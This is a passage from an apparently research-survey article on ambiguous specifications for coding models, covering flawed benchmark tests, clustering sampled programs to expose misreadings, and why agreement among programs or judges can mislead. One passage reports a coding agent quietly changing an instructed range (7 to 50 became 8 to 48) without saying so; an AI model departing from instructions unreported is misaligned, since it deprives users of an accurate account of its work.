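The two kinds of error change scores in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the leading agents' scores by an average of 14.56 percentage points, while counting every patch that passed the looser tests would raise scores by about 7 to 12 points. An agent's total score could therefore be roughly right even though the verdicts on many individual tasks are wrong, which doesn't help a user who wants to know whether a particular patch does what the issue's author meant.

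A test that distinguishes between two readings of a task must fail programs that follow one of them. This makes the test better if the description or the surrounding code settles which reading is right, and unfair if neither does. By Aggarwal and Hu's criterion, the hidden test for sorting in task 34 is too strict, because a competent developer could reasonably return the elements unsorted. Haing and colleagues count the same unsorted result as a violation of intent. Both judgements are sound, since the program does everything the user asked for but doesn't return the list they wanted.

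### Adding the missing requirement

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. They required a program that demonstrated each suspected error. To show that a test was too strict, a model had to write an alternative fix that followed the issue but failed the test. To show that a passing patch was wrong, they needed an input on which the patch broke existing behaviour that the developers' fix preserved.

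Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. Language models decided which alternative fixes were reasonable, so the 55% depends partly on their judgement, although two human reviewers agreed with most of the models' decisions in a small sample. Among 1,854 different passing patches on tasks that survived the audit, 26.1% were wrong, and the models reached no consensus that another 37.3% were correct.

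These errors matter in training because an agent receives a reward when its patch passes the tests. If the tests accept only one of several valid readings, training favours patches that match the developers' unstated choice. This could strengthen the shared defaults that make different models misread a request in the same way, but nobody has tested that.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also repaired some of the tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue while leaving the tests almost unchanged. On the repaired tasks, a small model's passes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts. For one task, adding a single sentence raised passes from zero to seven out of eight. The average didn't change on tasks that they left unchanged and measured again. The comparison covers only tasks for which a repair succeeded. Any extra sentence might also make a task easier, although two models checked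 that the additions didn't reveal the solution.

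## Finding ambiguity by comparing several programs

Someone has to notice that a requirement is missing before they can add it. One way to do this is to compare several programs written from the same specification. The comparison needs no expected results, so it doesn't depend on a test oracle that may be based on the same misreading as the programs. But it can reveal an ambiguity only if at least one program follows a different reading from the others.

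### From a difference to a question

HumanEval's letter-swapping task, on which DeepSeek-V3 followed the wrong reading 90% of the time, is a convenient example. A program must swap the case of all letters and replace each vowel with the letter two places later in the alphabet. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a vowel changes case as well. Semantic clustering would bring out the difference in five steps:

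1. Sample several programs from the description, say ten.
2. Generate inputs without expected results. Suppose these include "my" and "test".
3. Run every program on every input. For "my", all ten programs return "MY". For "test", nine return "TgST" and one returns "TGST".
4. Group the programs whose outputs match on every input. This gives one group of nine and one of a single program.
5. Take an input that separates the groups, here "test", and use it to write a question for the user or a correction to the description.

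With "my" as the only input, all ten programs would have landed in one group, because the word has no vowels.

Mu and colleagues built ClarifyGPT around this procedure in 2023. It asks a model for a few difficult inputs, then produces many more by small mutations, such as adding or subtracting one from a number or removing an item from a list. The model's inputs usually respect the rules of the task (balanced brackets, for instance), and the mutations take little compute. In the "maximum value" task, the list [3, "apple", 1.5, 7] gives 7 on both readings. Removing the 7 and lowering the 3 twice makes the readings give different answers, because the largest number is now 1.5 but the largest integer is 1. But each mutation keeps the type of the value it changes, so no series of them would put a decimal into a list that started with only integers and text.

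If the programs fall into more than one group, ClarifyGPT picks one program from each and asks the model to explain how they differ and write questions about the differences. It adds the questions and the user's answers to the description and generates the final program from the expanded description. The method doesn't suit programs that take images or files as input, or that return no value to compare.

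With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of the 427 tasks in a hand-checked version of MBPP and wrote an average of 2.85 questions for each. Ten researchers and developers answered the questions, with three people assigned to each task. GPT-4's first-attempt success rate rose from 70.96% to 80.80%, or about 42 more tasks. The participants worked out the intended behaviour from the benchmark's tests, so some answers may have revealed expected outputs. However, the rate also rose from 51.52% to 60.19% on a version with about 100 tests per task, and a few leaked outputs would be unlikely to explain that gain. When a model answered the questions instead of people, ClarifyGPT reached 78.69%, compared with 73.77% for GPT-Engineer, which asks questions about every task.

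Richter and Papadakis simulated the same kind of dialogue on deliberately unclear prompts. A model that knew the intended program played the user. On the ambiguous MBPP prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four, still below the 75.8% it achieved with the original wording. On HumanEval prompts with a requirement deleted, asking questions raised the rate from 71.4% to 82.9%, close to the 84.1% achieved with the original prompts.

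Part of the shortfall on MBPP comes from tasks on which all the programs behaved the same way, so ClarifyGPT had nothing to ask about. Another part comes from questions about the wrong detail, because ClarifyGPT can ask only about differences between the programs it has sampled. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists, and the answer won't correct the misreading they share.

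### Repairing the description

Jia and colleagues' tool, SpecFix, tries to resolve ambiguity without asking the user, by using the worked examples that many descriptions already contain. For each group of programs, it calculates the share of all samples that fall in the group and the share of the worked examples that the group's programs satisfy. It then picks the largest group that satisfies every example and prompts a model for the smallest change to the description that fits this group and rules out the others.

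In the letter-swapping task, SpecFix chose the smaller group of programs, the 10% that satisfied the worked example. It added the word "Additionally" to show that the two operations happen one after the other, and after that all of DeepSeek-V3's programs were correct. Jia and colleagues also tried an automated version of ClarifyGPT, in which a model answered the questions from the example. Four of its five questions were unrelated to any difference between the programs, and the answer to the fifth was inconclusive. None of the resulting programs passed.

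If every group fails the examples, SpecFix repairs one program until it passes and then compares it with the original. One task asked for the surface area of a pyramid without saying whether "height" meant the vertical height or the height along a sloping face. DeepSeek-V3's programs all behaved alike and failed the example. The repaired program used the sloping height, SpecFix added that meaning to the description, and the model's new programs were all correct. Without the worked example as a test oracle, SpecFix would have missed the problem because the programs agreed with each other.

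Across HumanEval+ and MBPP+ with three models, SpecFix rewrote 23.93% of the descriptions. First-attempt success rose by 4.3 percentage points across all tasks, which works out to about 18 points on the rewritten ones. Jia and colleagues report a 33.66% gain on those tasks, which must be a relative figure. Descriptions that one model repaired also improved other models' results by 9.6%, so the new wording was probably clearer in general, not just better suited to one model.

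SpecFix is riskier when a description has no worked example, because it then rewrites the text to favour the most common reading among the samples. In the letter-swapping task, that would have written the wrong reading into the description. The programs would then have agreed, removing the disagreement that might have prompted a question.

### How many programs and inputs

Suppose a description has two readings, and each sampled program follows one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. The chance that k programs all follow the same reading, so that the comparison finds nothing, is

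qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ.

| Share of programs following the commoner reading | 5 programs | 10 programs | 25 programs | 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 7% | below 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 78% | 37% |

Ten programs are usually enough to reveal both readings of a specification if the model's programs split fairly evenly between them. But if 99% of its programs follow one reading, a sample of 100 will still miss the other more than a third of the time.

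It takes about 300 matching samples to be 95% confident that no other behaviour appears in more than 1% of a model's programs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that drawing that many for all 378 MBPP+ tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with about $13 for ten samples per task. Sampling can stop as soon as a program behaves differently from the others, so only tasks on which the programs keep agreeing need the full number of samples.

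The inputs also have to separate the readings. If the readings give different outputs on a share d of inputs, then m inputs drawn at random all miss the difference with probability

(1 − d)ᵐ.

If the programs disagree on 10% of inputs, a test of 25 random inputs misses the disagreement about 7% of the time. If they disagree on only 1%, 100 inputs miss it 37% of the time and 300 miss it 5% of the time.

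A comparison succeeds only if both readings appear among the programs and at least one input separates them, so the chance of success is

[1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ] × [1 − (1 − d)ᵐ].

With q = 90%, ten programs, d = 1% and 100 inputs, this is about 0.65 × 0.63, or 41%. Using 400 inputs raises it to 64%. More inputs than that hardly help, because in 35% of cases all ten programs follow the same reading.

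The input formula is optimistic because models and mutation rules don't draw inputs at random. The size of d depends on whether the generator produces the relevant kind of input. Richter and Papadakis compared the benchmarks' own inputs with 1,000 generated inputs per task, using programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for unclear prompts. On most of the benchmarks, the generated inputs did slightly worse, and the number of tasks on which all the programs looked alike but were wrong rose by 3% to 14%. On LiveCodeBench, that number fell by almost half. They suggest that the generated inputs fitted the model's understanding of those problems better. Another possibility is that some of the generated inputs broke the problems' stated limits, where programs can differ without either being wrong.

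### What agreement is worth

A user can also treat the size of the largest group as a measure of confidence. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, tested this with 50 programs per task from each of two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Their system returns a program from the largest group if that group contains at least a chosen share of the samples, and otherwise returns nothing.

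On 212 LiveCodeBench tasks, about 65% of the individual programs were wrong. With the threshold set to allow 2% errors, the system answered 36.8% of the tasks. A single program would get about 35% right on average, so the system kept about as many correct answers and withheld nearly all the wrong ones. With a stricter threshold, it made no errors but answered only 15.6% of the tasks.

These error rates would probably be higher on new tasks, because Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the thresholds using the same tasks on which they measured the errors. The perfect record also covers only about 33 answers. A system that was wrong 5% of the time would have an 18% chance of getting 33 in a row right.

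On HumanEval, four wrong programs had enough support to pass the 2% threshold. Ravuri and Amarasinghe traced all four to misunderstandings of the task description. When they added one clarifying sentence to each description, the model produced correct programs with high agreement. The description is therefore a sensible place to look when samples agree strongly but are wrong, though this evidence comes from only four tasks.

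Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury* (not the Liu of EvalPlus), compared single programs from four models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The comparison used an average of 24.5 inputs for each of the 164 HumanEval+ problems, and a program from the largest group then went through the benchmark's tests:

| | Problems | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four programs agreed | 147 | 140 | 7 | 95.2% |
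| The programs split | 17 | 9 | 8 | 52.9% |

A split was a strong warning, since the chosen program failed nearly half the time, compared with one time in 20 when all four programs agreed. But only eight of the 15 failures were on split problems, and the chosen program passed on nine of the 17 split problems. With so few split problems, the 52.9% pass rate on them could easily have been 35% or 70%. (The counts of passes and failures are calculated from the published rates.)

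Liu's results also support sampling from several models. On mathematics and science questions, the correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for repeated answers from one model and 0.47 for answers from models in different families. Sampling a second model is therefore more likely to reveal a different behaviour than sampling the first model again.

### Differences in larger systems

The same idea works on finished software. The standards for 5G mobile networks define the format of each message formally but describe in English what a device should do when it receives one. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the text doesn't determine how a device should respond to a valid message. They tested these cases on OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, two independently built implementations.

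Their system, SpecLens, starts from the text instead of the programs. It treats a protocol as a machine that moves from one state to another when a message arrives. For each state and message, the specification should allow exactly one next state. It has a gap if it allows none and a fork if it allows two or more. A language model finds candidate cases and lists the behaviours the text permits. Ordinary software then compares these behaviours to find an observation that would tell them apart, and the model fills in realistic values to complete the test.

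The tests found 60 real differences between the two implementations. One concerns a message that tells a base station to close some of a phone's data sessions. The standard doesn't specify how to handle the message if it lists a session that is no longer active. OpenAirInterface skips that session and closes the others, but srsRAN rejects the whole command and disconnects the phone.

In 32 of the 60 cases, the implementations took conflicting actions, such as accepting and rejecting the same message. In 12, they sent different notifications. The other 16 differences were in internal state, and only a later operation revealed them. Comparing only the immediate responses to a single message would have missed these, so programs that keep state need to run on sequences of inputs.

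Dang and colleagues provide good evidence that searching for inputs on which programs give different outputs can find ambiguities with practical consequences. They don't measure how often coding agents choose different readings, because they compared existing implementations, not fresh samples from one prompt.

Inguglia (2026), in *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, compared two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both received the same written plan for testing a search for colliding black holes. Each agent had to add 100 simulated signals to simulated detector noise and count how many the search detected. A signal counted as detected if its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), a measure of how far it stands out from the noise, was above 8.

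For a second run, Inguglia told the agents to rescale the signals to "SNR in [7,50]". Codex drew target values from 7 to 50, while Claude Code drew them from 8 to 48, apparently because it took the detection threshold as a lower limit. Codex's search found 99 of its 100 signals and missed one with a measured SNR of 7.97. Claude Code's search found all 100. Neither agent mentioned that the instruction could be read in two ways or asked which reading was right.

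This difference was hard to detect from the final counts, because each agent drew its own random targets and 99 against 100 looks like chance. It is obvious only from intermediate values, in this case the ranges that the agents used. When agents carry out a long analysis, it is therefore worth comparing their settings and assumptions as well as their results.

Inguglia calls the instruction ambiguous because it didn't say how the range related to the detection threshold. This is debatable, since the instruction plainly gives 7 as the lower limit. Claude Code's choice is better described as an unreported departure from the instruction than as an equally good reading. The study covers one simple analysis and two runs, so it gives no estimate of how often such differences occur.

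### Ambiguity, bugs and false alarms

Richter and Papadakis argue that disagreement between programs shows uncertainty in the model, and that ambiguity is only one possible cause. ClarifyGPT is therefore too simple in treating any disagreement as a sign of an unclear description. Their figures support this argument. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B, two programs from the same model gave different outputs on a random test input 22% to 29% of the time on hard LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 10% to 21% on deliberately ambiguous MBPP tasks. The LiveCodeBench prompts also had a requirement deleted, but this barely changed how often the models succeeded.

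Ravuri and Amarasinghe examined the LiveCodeBench tasks on which even the largest group was wrong. Their totals imply that 52 of about 110 tasks failed because the program was too slow, 22 because of small slips or incomplete code, and 17 because of an unsuitable algorithm. Seven tasks had several valid outputs. Only 14 failed because the model overlooked a constraint, and in those cases the description may well have stated it. Asking the user to clarify the task would not have helped with most of the others.

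A separating input makes the diagnosis easier, because someone can check specific outputs against the description:

| Cause of the difference | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The description permits both outputs, and the user wants one | A stale session closes one connection or disconnects the phone | Ask the user or clarify the text |
| The description permits only one output | A program uses "less than" where the text requires "at most" | Fix the program |
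| The task accepts several outputs | A program may return the items in any order | Compare the outputs by a rule that accepts every valid answer |
| The calculations differ slightly | Two searches report average SNRs of 298.8 and 298.7 | Allow a small tolerance |
| The input breaks the task's rules | A program that expects balanced brackets receives unbalanced ones | Discard the input |

The SNR figures come from the first run of Inguglia's experiment, in which the two agents agreed on the task and both found all 100 signals. Grouping programs by exact output would still have put theirs in different groups.

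Some differences need no action even though the specification allows both behaviours. For example, when a server updates an internet domain's records, the standard requires it to increase a serial number but doesn't say by how much. Dang and colleagues sent the same three changes to several servers. Two raised the number by one, and another raised it by three.

Deliberate freedom of this kind also causes false alarms when a model searches the text directly. Dang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 whole 5G specifications and asked them to list underspecified passages, without the structure that SpecLens imposes. Of the 530 findings, 244 were genuine. Another 185 mistook optional features or choices left to the network operator for omissions, and one of these quoted the clause that gave the operator the choice. When the smaller GPT-5.4 mini was used with SpecLens, expert readers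 or a review of the two implementations' code supported 185 of its 197 findings. SpecLens drops a finding if every behaviour the text permits would look the same from outside. The same check would spare users some of ClarifyGPT's unnecessary questions.

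## What agreement between programs cannot reveal

A false alarm makes the user answer an unnecessary question. The opposite error is worse, because all the programs agree, the system asks nothing, and the user receives a program that does the wrong thing. This happens in detrimental collapse, which Richter and Papadakis argue nobody can distinguish from benign collapse without an oracle.

### The argument from identical outputs

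The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The comparison uses only the sampled programs' outputs on a set of inputs.
2. If every program follows the intended reading, all the outputs match and the programs form one group.
3. If every program follows the same wrong reading, all the outputs match and the programs again form one group.
4. The grouping is therefore the same in both cases, and so is anything calculated from it, such as the semantic entropy, which is zero.

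Seeing a program's output helps only someone who already knows which answer the user wants. In the "maximum value" task, programs that follow one reading return 12.5 for [3, "apple", 12.5, 7], and programs that follow the other return 7. Suppose two users send a model the same request, but one wants the largest number and the other wants the largest integer. The model receives identical text, so its chance of writing any given program is the same for both users. A procedure that uses only the description and the programs must also treat the two users alike. If all the programs return the largest number, it will accept them for both users, including the one who wanted the integer.

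This applies only when the description leaves the choice open. If a worked example fits just one reading, a system can test the programs against it and reject them if they fail, even when they all agree, as SpecFix did in the pyramid task.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a similar result for language models that judge answers instead of writing programs. They treat each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. If five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, the scores can't show whether its quality is 8 and the judges are right, or its quality is 5 and every judge is three points too generous.

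In the simplest version of their model, each error consists of a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is separate for each judge. For J judges,

variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Adding judges reduces the effect of their separate errors but not the effect of the error they share, and the shared error doesn't show up in their disagreement. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting it requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

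The outside measure has to be accurate, because random error in it provably looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Coding benchmarks have a version of this problem. The tests for the "maximum value" task require an integer, so every program that follows the ordinary meaning of the words appears to share a mistake.

### How much agreement raises the odds

The natural reply is that evidence can be useful without being conclusive. If a model usually gets tasks right, most of its unanimous groups should be right too. Let R be the share of tasks on which all the programs are alike and right, and W the share on which they are alike and wrong. When the programs agree, the chance that they are right is

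R / (R + W).

Valentin and colleagues measured how often programs from 16 models gave a wrong output on a random input. Errors were less common, but still occurred, on tasks with no observed disagreement among ten programs. The average error rate was 30% across all MBPP tasks and 19% on those without observed disagreement. On HumanEval, the rates were 11% and 5%.

Richter and Papadakis's results for GPT-4.1-mini on unclear prompts allow the same comparison:

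| Unclear prompts | Chance that one program is right | Chance that ten agreeing programs are right |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 36% | 54% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 33% | 42% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 11% | 13% |
| HumanEval+, one requirement deleted | 71% | 86% |
| LiveCodeBench, one requirement deleted | 25% | 40% |

(The last column is calculated from the published rates of collapse.)

Agreement raised the chance of being right in every row, by 2 to 18 percentage points. But ten matching programs were right 86% of the time on one set of prompts and 13% of the time on another. A user with ten matching programs can't tell which row applies, because that depends on how clear the request was.

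For a particular model, agreement can also be almost no evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of runs. The most common answer was right in 52% of those runs, compared with 48% of all runs. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, it was right in 72% of high-agreement runs, compared with 58% of all runs. The questions were difficult rather than ambiguous, so these figures don't measure misreading, but they show that a model can agree with itself more often than a smaller one without being right more often.

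Agreement between models from different companies can mislead in the same way. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same written guide for classifying why students had made mistakes in maths tutoring. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 100 excerpts, pairs of models scored 0.755 to 0.781 with each other, but each model scored only 0.524 to 0.597 with the classification two researchers had settled on. The researchers' own first attempts agreed at 0.588, so their final answers are also open to dispute. Even so, the models' agreement alone would have made the task look much clearer than the researchers found it.

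Agreement is therefore still evidence, but its strength depends on R and W for requests of the same kind, and measuring R and W requires an oracle. A confidence level measured on carefully written benchmark tasks will probably be too high for a vague request.

### What 300 matching programs establish

Drawing more programs can make a different conclusion secure, namely that the model rarely does anything else. Suppose a share ε of a model's programs behave differently from the main group. The chance that k independent samples all miss them is (1 − ε)ᵏ. Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for k gives

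k = log δ / log(1 − ε).

Valentin and colleagues derived this formula for the chance that two random programs disagree on a random input, and Richter and Papadakis adapted it to the chance that a new program falls outside the group. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, k is 299, so it takes about 300 matching programs to be 95% confident that the next one has less than a 1% chance of behaving differently.

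Smaller samples support much weaker conclusions:

| Matching programs | Largest share of other behaviour still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten matching programs, the usual number in these experiments, are thus compatible with a model that does something else a quarter of the time.

The bound concerns what the model will produce, not which readings the text allows. If all 300 programs sampled from Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number, that would be good evidence that the model almost never writes a program that returns the largest integer. The request would still be just as ambiguous. For a user who wanted the integer, a tighter bound would mean that further sampling is less likely to produce the right program.

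It also holds only for the same model, prompt and temperature, and for differences that the chosen inputs can show. The samples have to be independent, and they might not be if a provider stores and reuses answers. Richter and Papadakis reduced this risk by sampling in separate sessions with different access keys. They also found collapse in an open model.

### More samples and higher temperature

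Larger samples and higher temperatures do reduce detrimental collapse. Richter and Papadakis varied each of them for GPT-4.1-mini, using the original task descriptions:

| Programs per task | Temperature | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Cost of all MBPP+ tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 24.1% | 12.1% | 73.1% | $0.14 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 19.6% | 6.7% | 52.2% | $0.72 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 32.4% | $1.44 |
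| 25 | 0.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 26.4% | $3.59 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 15.1% | 6.1% | 38.5% | $1.44 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 37.4% | $1.44 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.3% | 3.0% | 30.1% | $1.44 |

A single program always agrees with itself, so the top row is the share of tasks that the model got wrong. Going from 10 programs to 25 exposed disagreement on about ten more MBPP tasks but no additional HumanEval tasks.

Generating 25 programs for every MBPP task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $33, or nine cents per task. Generating 300 would cost about a dollar per task. Richter and Papadakis call that prohibitive across thousands of functions, which is fair for routine code. A dollar is cheap for one important function, but the result would still support only the limited conclusion above.

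Valentin and colleagues measured what share of the tasks on which GPT-4o made errors showed any disagreement between programs. On MBPP, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased that share from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost. Sampling 50 programs instead of 10 at a fixed temperature increased it from 72% to 81%, but raised the cost from $9 to $44.

Part of this improvement may have little to do with misreadings, because a higher temperature also causes more random errors, and an error in one program out of ten creates a disagreement that is easy to detect. A task also stops counting as detrimental collapse once any program behaves differently, even if the new behaviour is wrong too. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote 25 programs for each ambiguous MBPP prompt, all 25 still behaved the same way on 43.9% of tasks. On 51.6% of tasks, none of the 25 was correct, compared with about 17% for the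 original wording.

### Asking until the programs agree

Richter and Papadakis's simulated dialogues raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%. But the share of tasks where all its programs were alike and wrong also rose, from 23.0% to 37.3% after one question and to 48.7% by the end of the dialogues.

Both figures can rise because the dialogue stops only when all the programs agree. At the start, all ten programs were right on 27.3% of tasks, all were wrong in the same way on 23.0%, and they disagreed on the remaining 49.7%. By the end no disagreement was left, so every task was either uniformly right or uniformly wrong. Slightly more than half of the tasks that began with disagreement ended up wrong, and the rest ended up right.

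The same calculation works for the other benchmarks:

| Unclear prompts | Alike and right at the start | Alike and wrong at the start | Disagreement at the start | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 27.3% | 23.0% | 49.7% | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 23.8% | 32.3% | 43.9% | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 7.4% | 49.7% | 42.9% | 13.8% | 86.2% |
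| HumanEval+, one requirement deleted | 65.2% | 11.0% | 23.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, one requirement deleted | 21.4% | 31.9% | 46.7% | 26.4% | 73.6% |

Asking questions about the requirements still helped. On the ambiguous tasks where the programs disagreed, a single program was right about 18% of the time before any questions, compared with 48% afterwards. On HumanEval, about three quarters of the tasks with disagreement ended up right. On LiveCodeBench only about one in nine did, probably because the problems were hard and clarifying the requirements would not supply the algorithm.

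The dialogue removes the warning that disagreement between programs provides. Before the dialogue, the programs disagreed on half of the ambiguous tasks, which a cautious user could have noticed. Afterwards they disagreed on none, but the final program was wrong almost half the time. A user who has just answered several questions is also likely to trust the result more. A system could keep the warning by reporting that its programs disagreed at first.

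### Inspecting the confident errors

The four wrong HumanEval programs that passed Ravuri and Amarasinghe's confidence threshold give a closer look at what high agreement can hide. Each clarifying sentence settled one detail:

| Task | What the added sentence settles | Example already in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Sort integers by the sum of their digits | In a negative number, only the first digit counts as negative | The result is −1, −11, 1, −12, 11 |
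| Decide whether the length of two intervals' overlap is a prime number | The length from a to b is b − a | An overlap from 2 to 3 has length 1 |
| Decide whether a text ends in a letter that stands alone | Spaces at the end count | "apple pi e " gives False |
| Combine numbers and operators into an expression and evaluate it | The usual order of operations applies | 2 + 3 * 4 − 5 gives 9 |

In every case, an example in the original description ruled out the alternative. For instance, if one counted the whole numbers in the overlap from 2 to 3, its length would be 2. GPT-4o therefore misread descriptions that a careful reader could have followed, despite instructions to work through the examples. Ravuri and Amarasinghe don't report what the wrong programs did. If those programs followed the alternatives that the new sentences exclude, running them on the examples would have exposed all four.

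Ravuri and Amarasinghe conclude that the remaining errors come from misinterpreted prompts rather than random mistakes. Their HumanEval results fit this conclusion, but their LiveCodeBench results are more mixed. To avoid all errors, the system had to set its threshold above its most confident wrong answer, so it could answer 33 of 212 tasks. Removing the 14 tasks on which the model had overlooked a constraint raised this to 54, and removing another 17 on which it had used an unsuitable algorithm raised it to 78. Programs can therefore agree strongly on either a misreading or a bad algorithm, and their agreement alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

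In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) looked for confident errors in agents that search for information. Four models each answered 200 questions from HotpotQA ten times. HotpotQA is a benchmark that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or give its final answer. Mehta called an agent consistent on a question if its ten runs contained at most two different sequences of actions.

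Agents were consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions. These cases made up 61% of the errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four models, but only 25% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. For three of the models, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points over a single run, to 87% to 88%, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The same rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by barely one point.

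On the hardest questions, about 30% of the answers counted as consistent errors were correct but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". The remaining cases mostly aren't about what a user meant, because the questions ask for facts. Mehta also ran the agents on SWE-bench, but on most of those tasks compared only how much their behaviour varied, so the study doesn't show how often consistent coding agents are wrong.

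### When two checkers accept the same false claim

Developers often ask a second model to check the first one's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how often such a pair will both accept something false. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept a false claim is

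p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors adds 1.6 percentage points, which raises the rate to about 2.1%, four times as high. The largest possible rate is 5%, when the weaker model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts.

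A more independent checker isn't always an improvement. If a model that accepts 15% of false claims replaces the one with the 5% error rate, the pair's rate rises to about 2.6%, even with a correlation of only 0.1. Gorbett and colleagues found that this trade-off matters in practice when they tested 15 open models on five sets of claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered shared false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared false acceptance rose slightly.

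Contradictions expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two was true. For example, one claim might be that 61 is less than 72, and the other that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, which is clear even without an answer key. In their worked example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so a contradiction check catches those errors. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the check misses the errors.

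Gorbett and colleagues applied the check to the models' written answers. After they corrected for a tendency to answer yes, it caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The check catches few errors when models rarely contradict themselves, however many errors they share.

These were fixed claims that were either true or false, not programs, so the percentages don't apply to code. But a shared misreading would probably resemble the four errors that the check missed. A model that takes "maximum value" to mean the largest number will accept 12.5 as the result for [3, "apple", 12.5, 7] and reject 7. Its judgements are consistent with each other and with the misreading, so checking them for contradictions would find none.

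A model's internal activations contain information that its answers leave out, so reading them might get around the first premise of the argument. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both models accepted by how close the classifiers had come to rejecting them. With one type of classifier, this placed a shared error above a correct agreement 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking. But the classifiers were trained on claims with known answers, and no such answers exist for an unstated intention. The same text also produces the same activations whoever sends it, so reading them might show that a model had represented both the integer and the number, but not which one a particular user wanted.

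## Asking questions and bringing in outside information

When two users send the same request but want different programs, the information that tells them apart has to come from outside the request, most obviously from the user. ClarifyGPT, built by Mu and colleagues, asks the user a question only when sampled programs disagree, so it asks nothing when they all share a misreading. Other methods don't need a disagreement. A system can have a model list the possible readings or identify what the request leaves out, or it can show the user a specific input with a proposed output.

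### Listing the readings

A request to "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" has two readings, because the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to write out each reading of such a request with a matching database query, so that the user can pick one. The model writes the readings one after another in a single response, so it can make each one different from those already listed. Separate samples can't do this, and they didn't recover the full range of readings in Saparina and Lapata's experiments.

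The model lists possible readings of the specification, and the user chooses one. This can correct a misreading that all the samples share, provided the model can describe the intended reading when it looks for alternatives. If that reading isn't on the list, the user has only wrong options to choose from.

Prompting alone often produces incomplete lists of answers. On ambiguous requests from Ambrosia, a set of database questions, a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters gave every valid answer 18.3% of the time, and a version with four billion parameters did so 3.8% of the time. Saparina and Lapata raised the small model's rate to 74.1% by training it with rewards for covering all the valid answers to ambiguous questions and for avoiding extra answers to clear ones. On a second benchmark that it hadn't trained on, the small model's rate was 49.1%, compared with 38.2% for the prompted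 large one, which suggests that much of its advantage on Ambrosia depended on familiar material.

The trained model also listed many false alternatives. Only 40.7% of the answers it listed for clear questions about a text passage were correct, compared with 74.7% for clear database questions. A user who often sees irrelevant alternatives may stop reading the list.

### Asking what is missing

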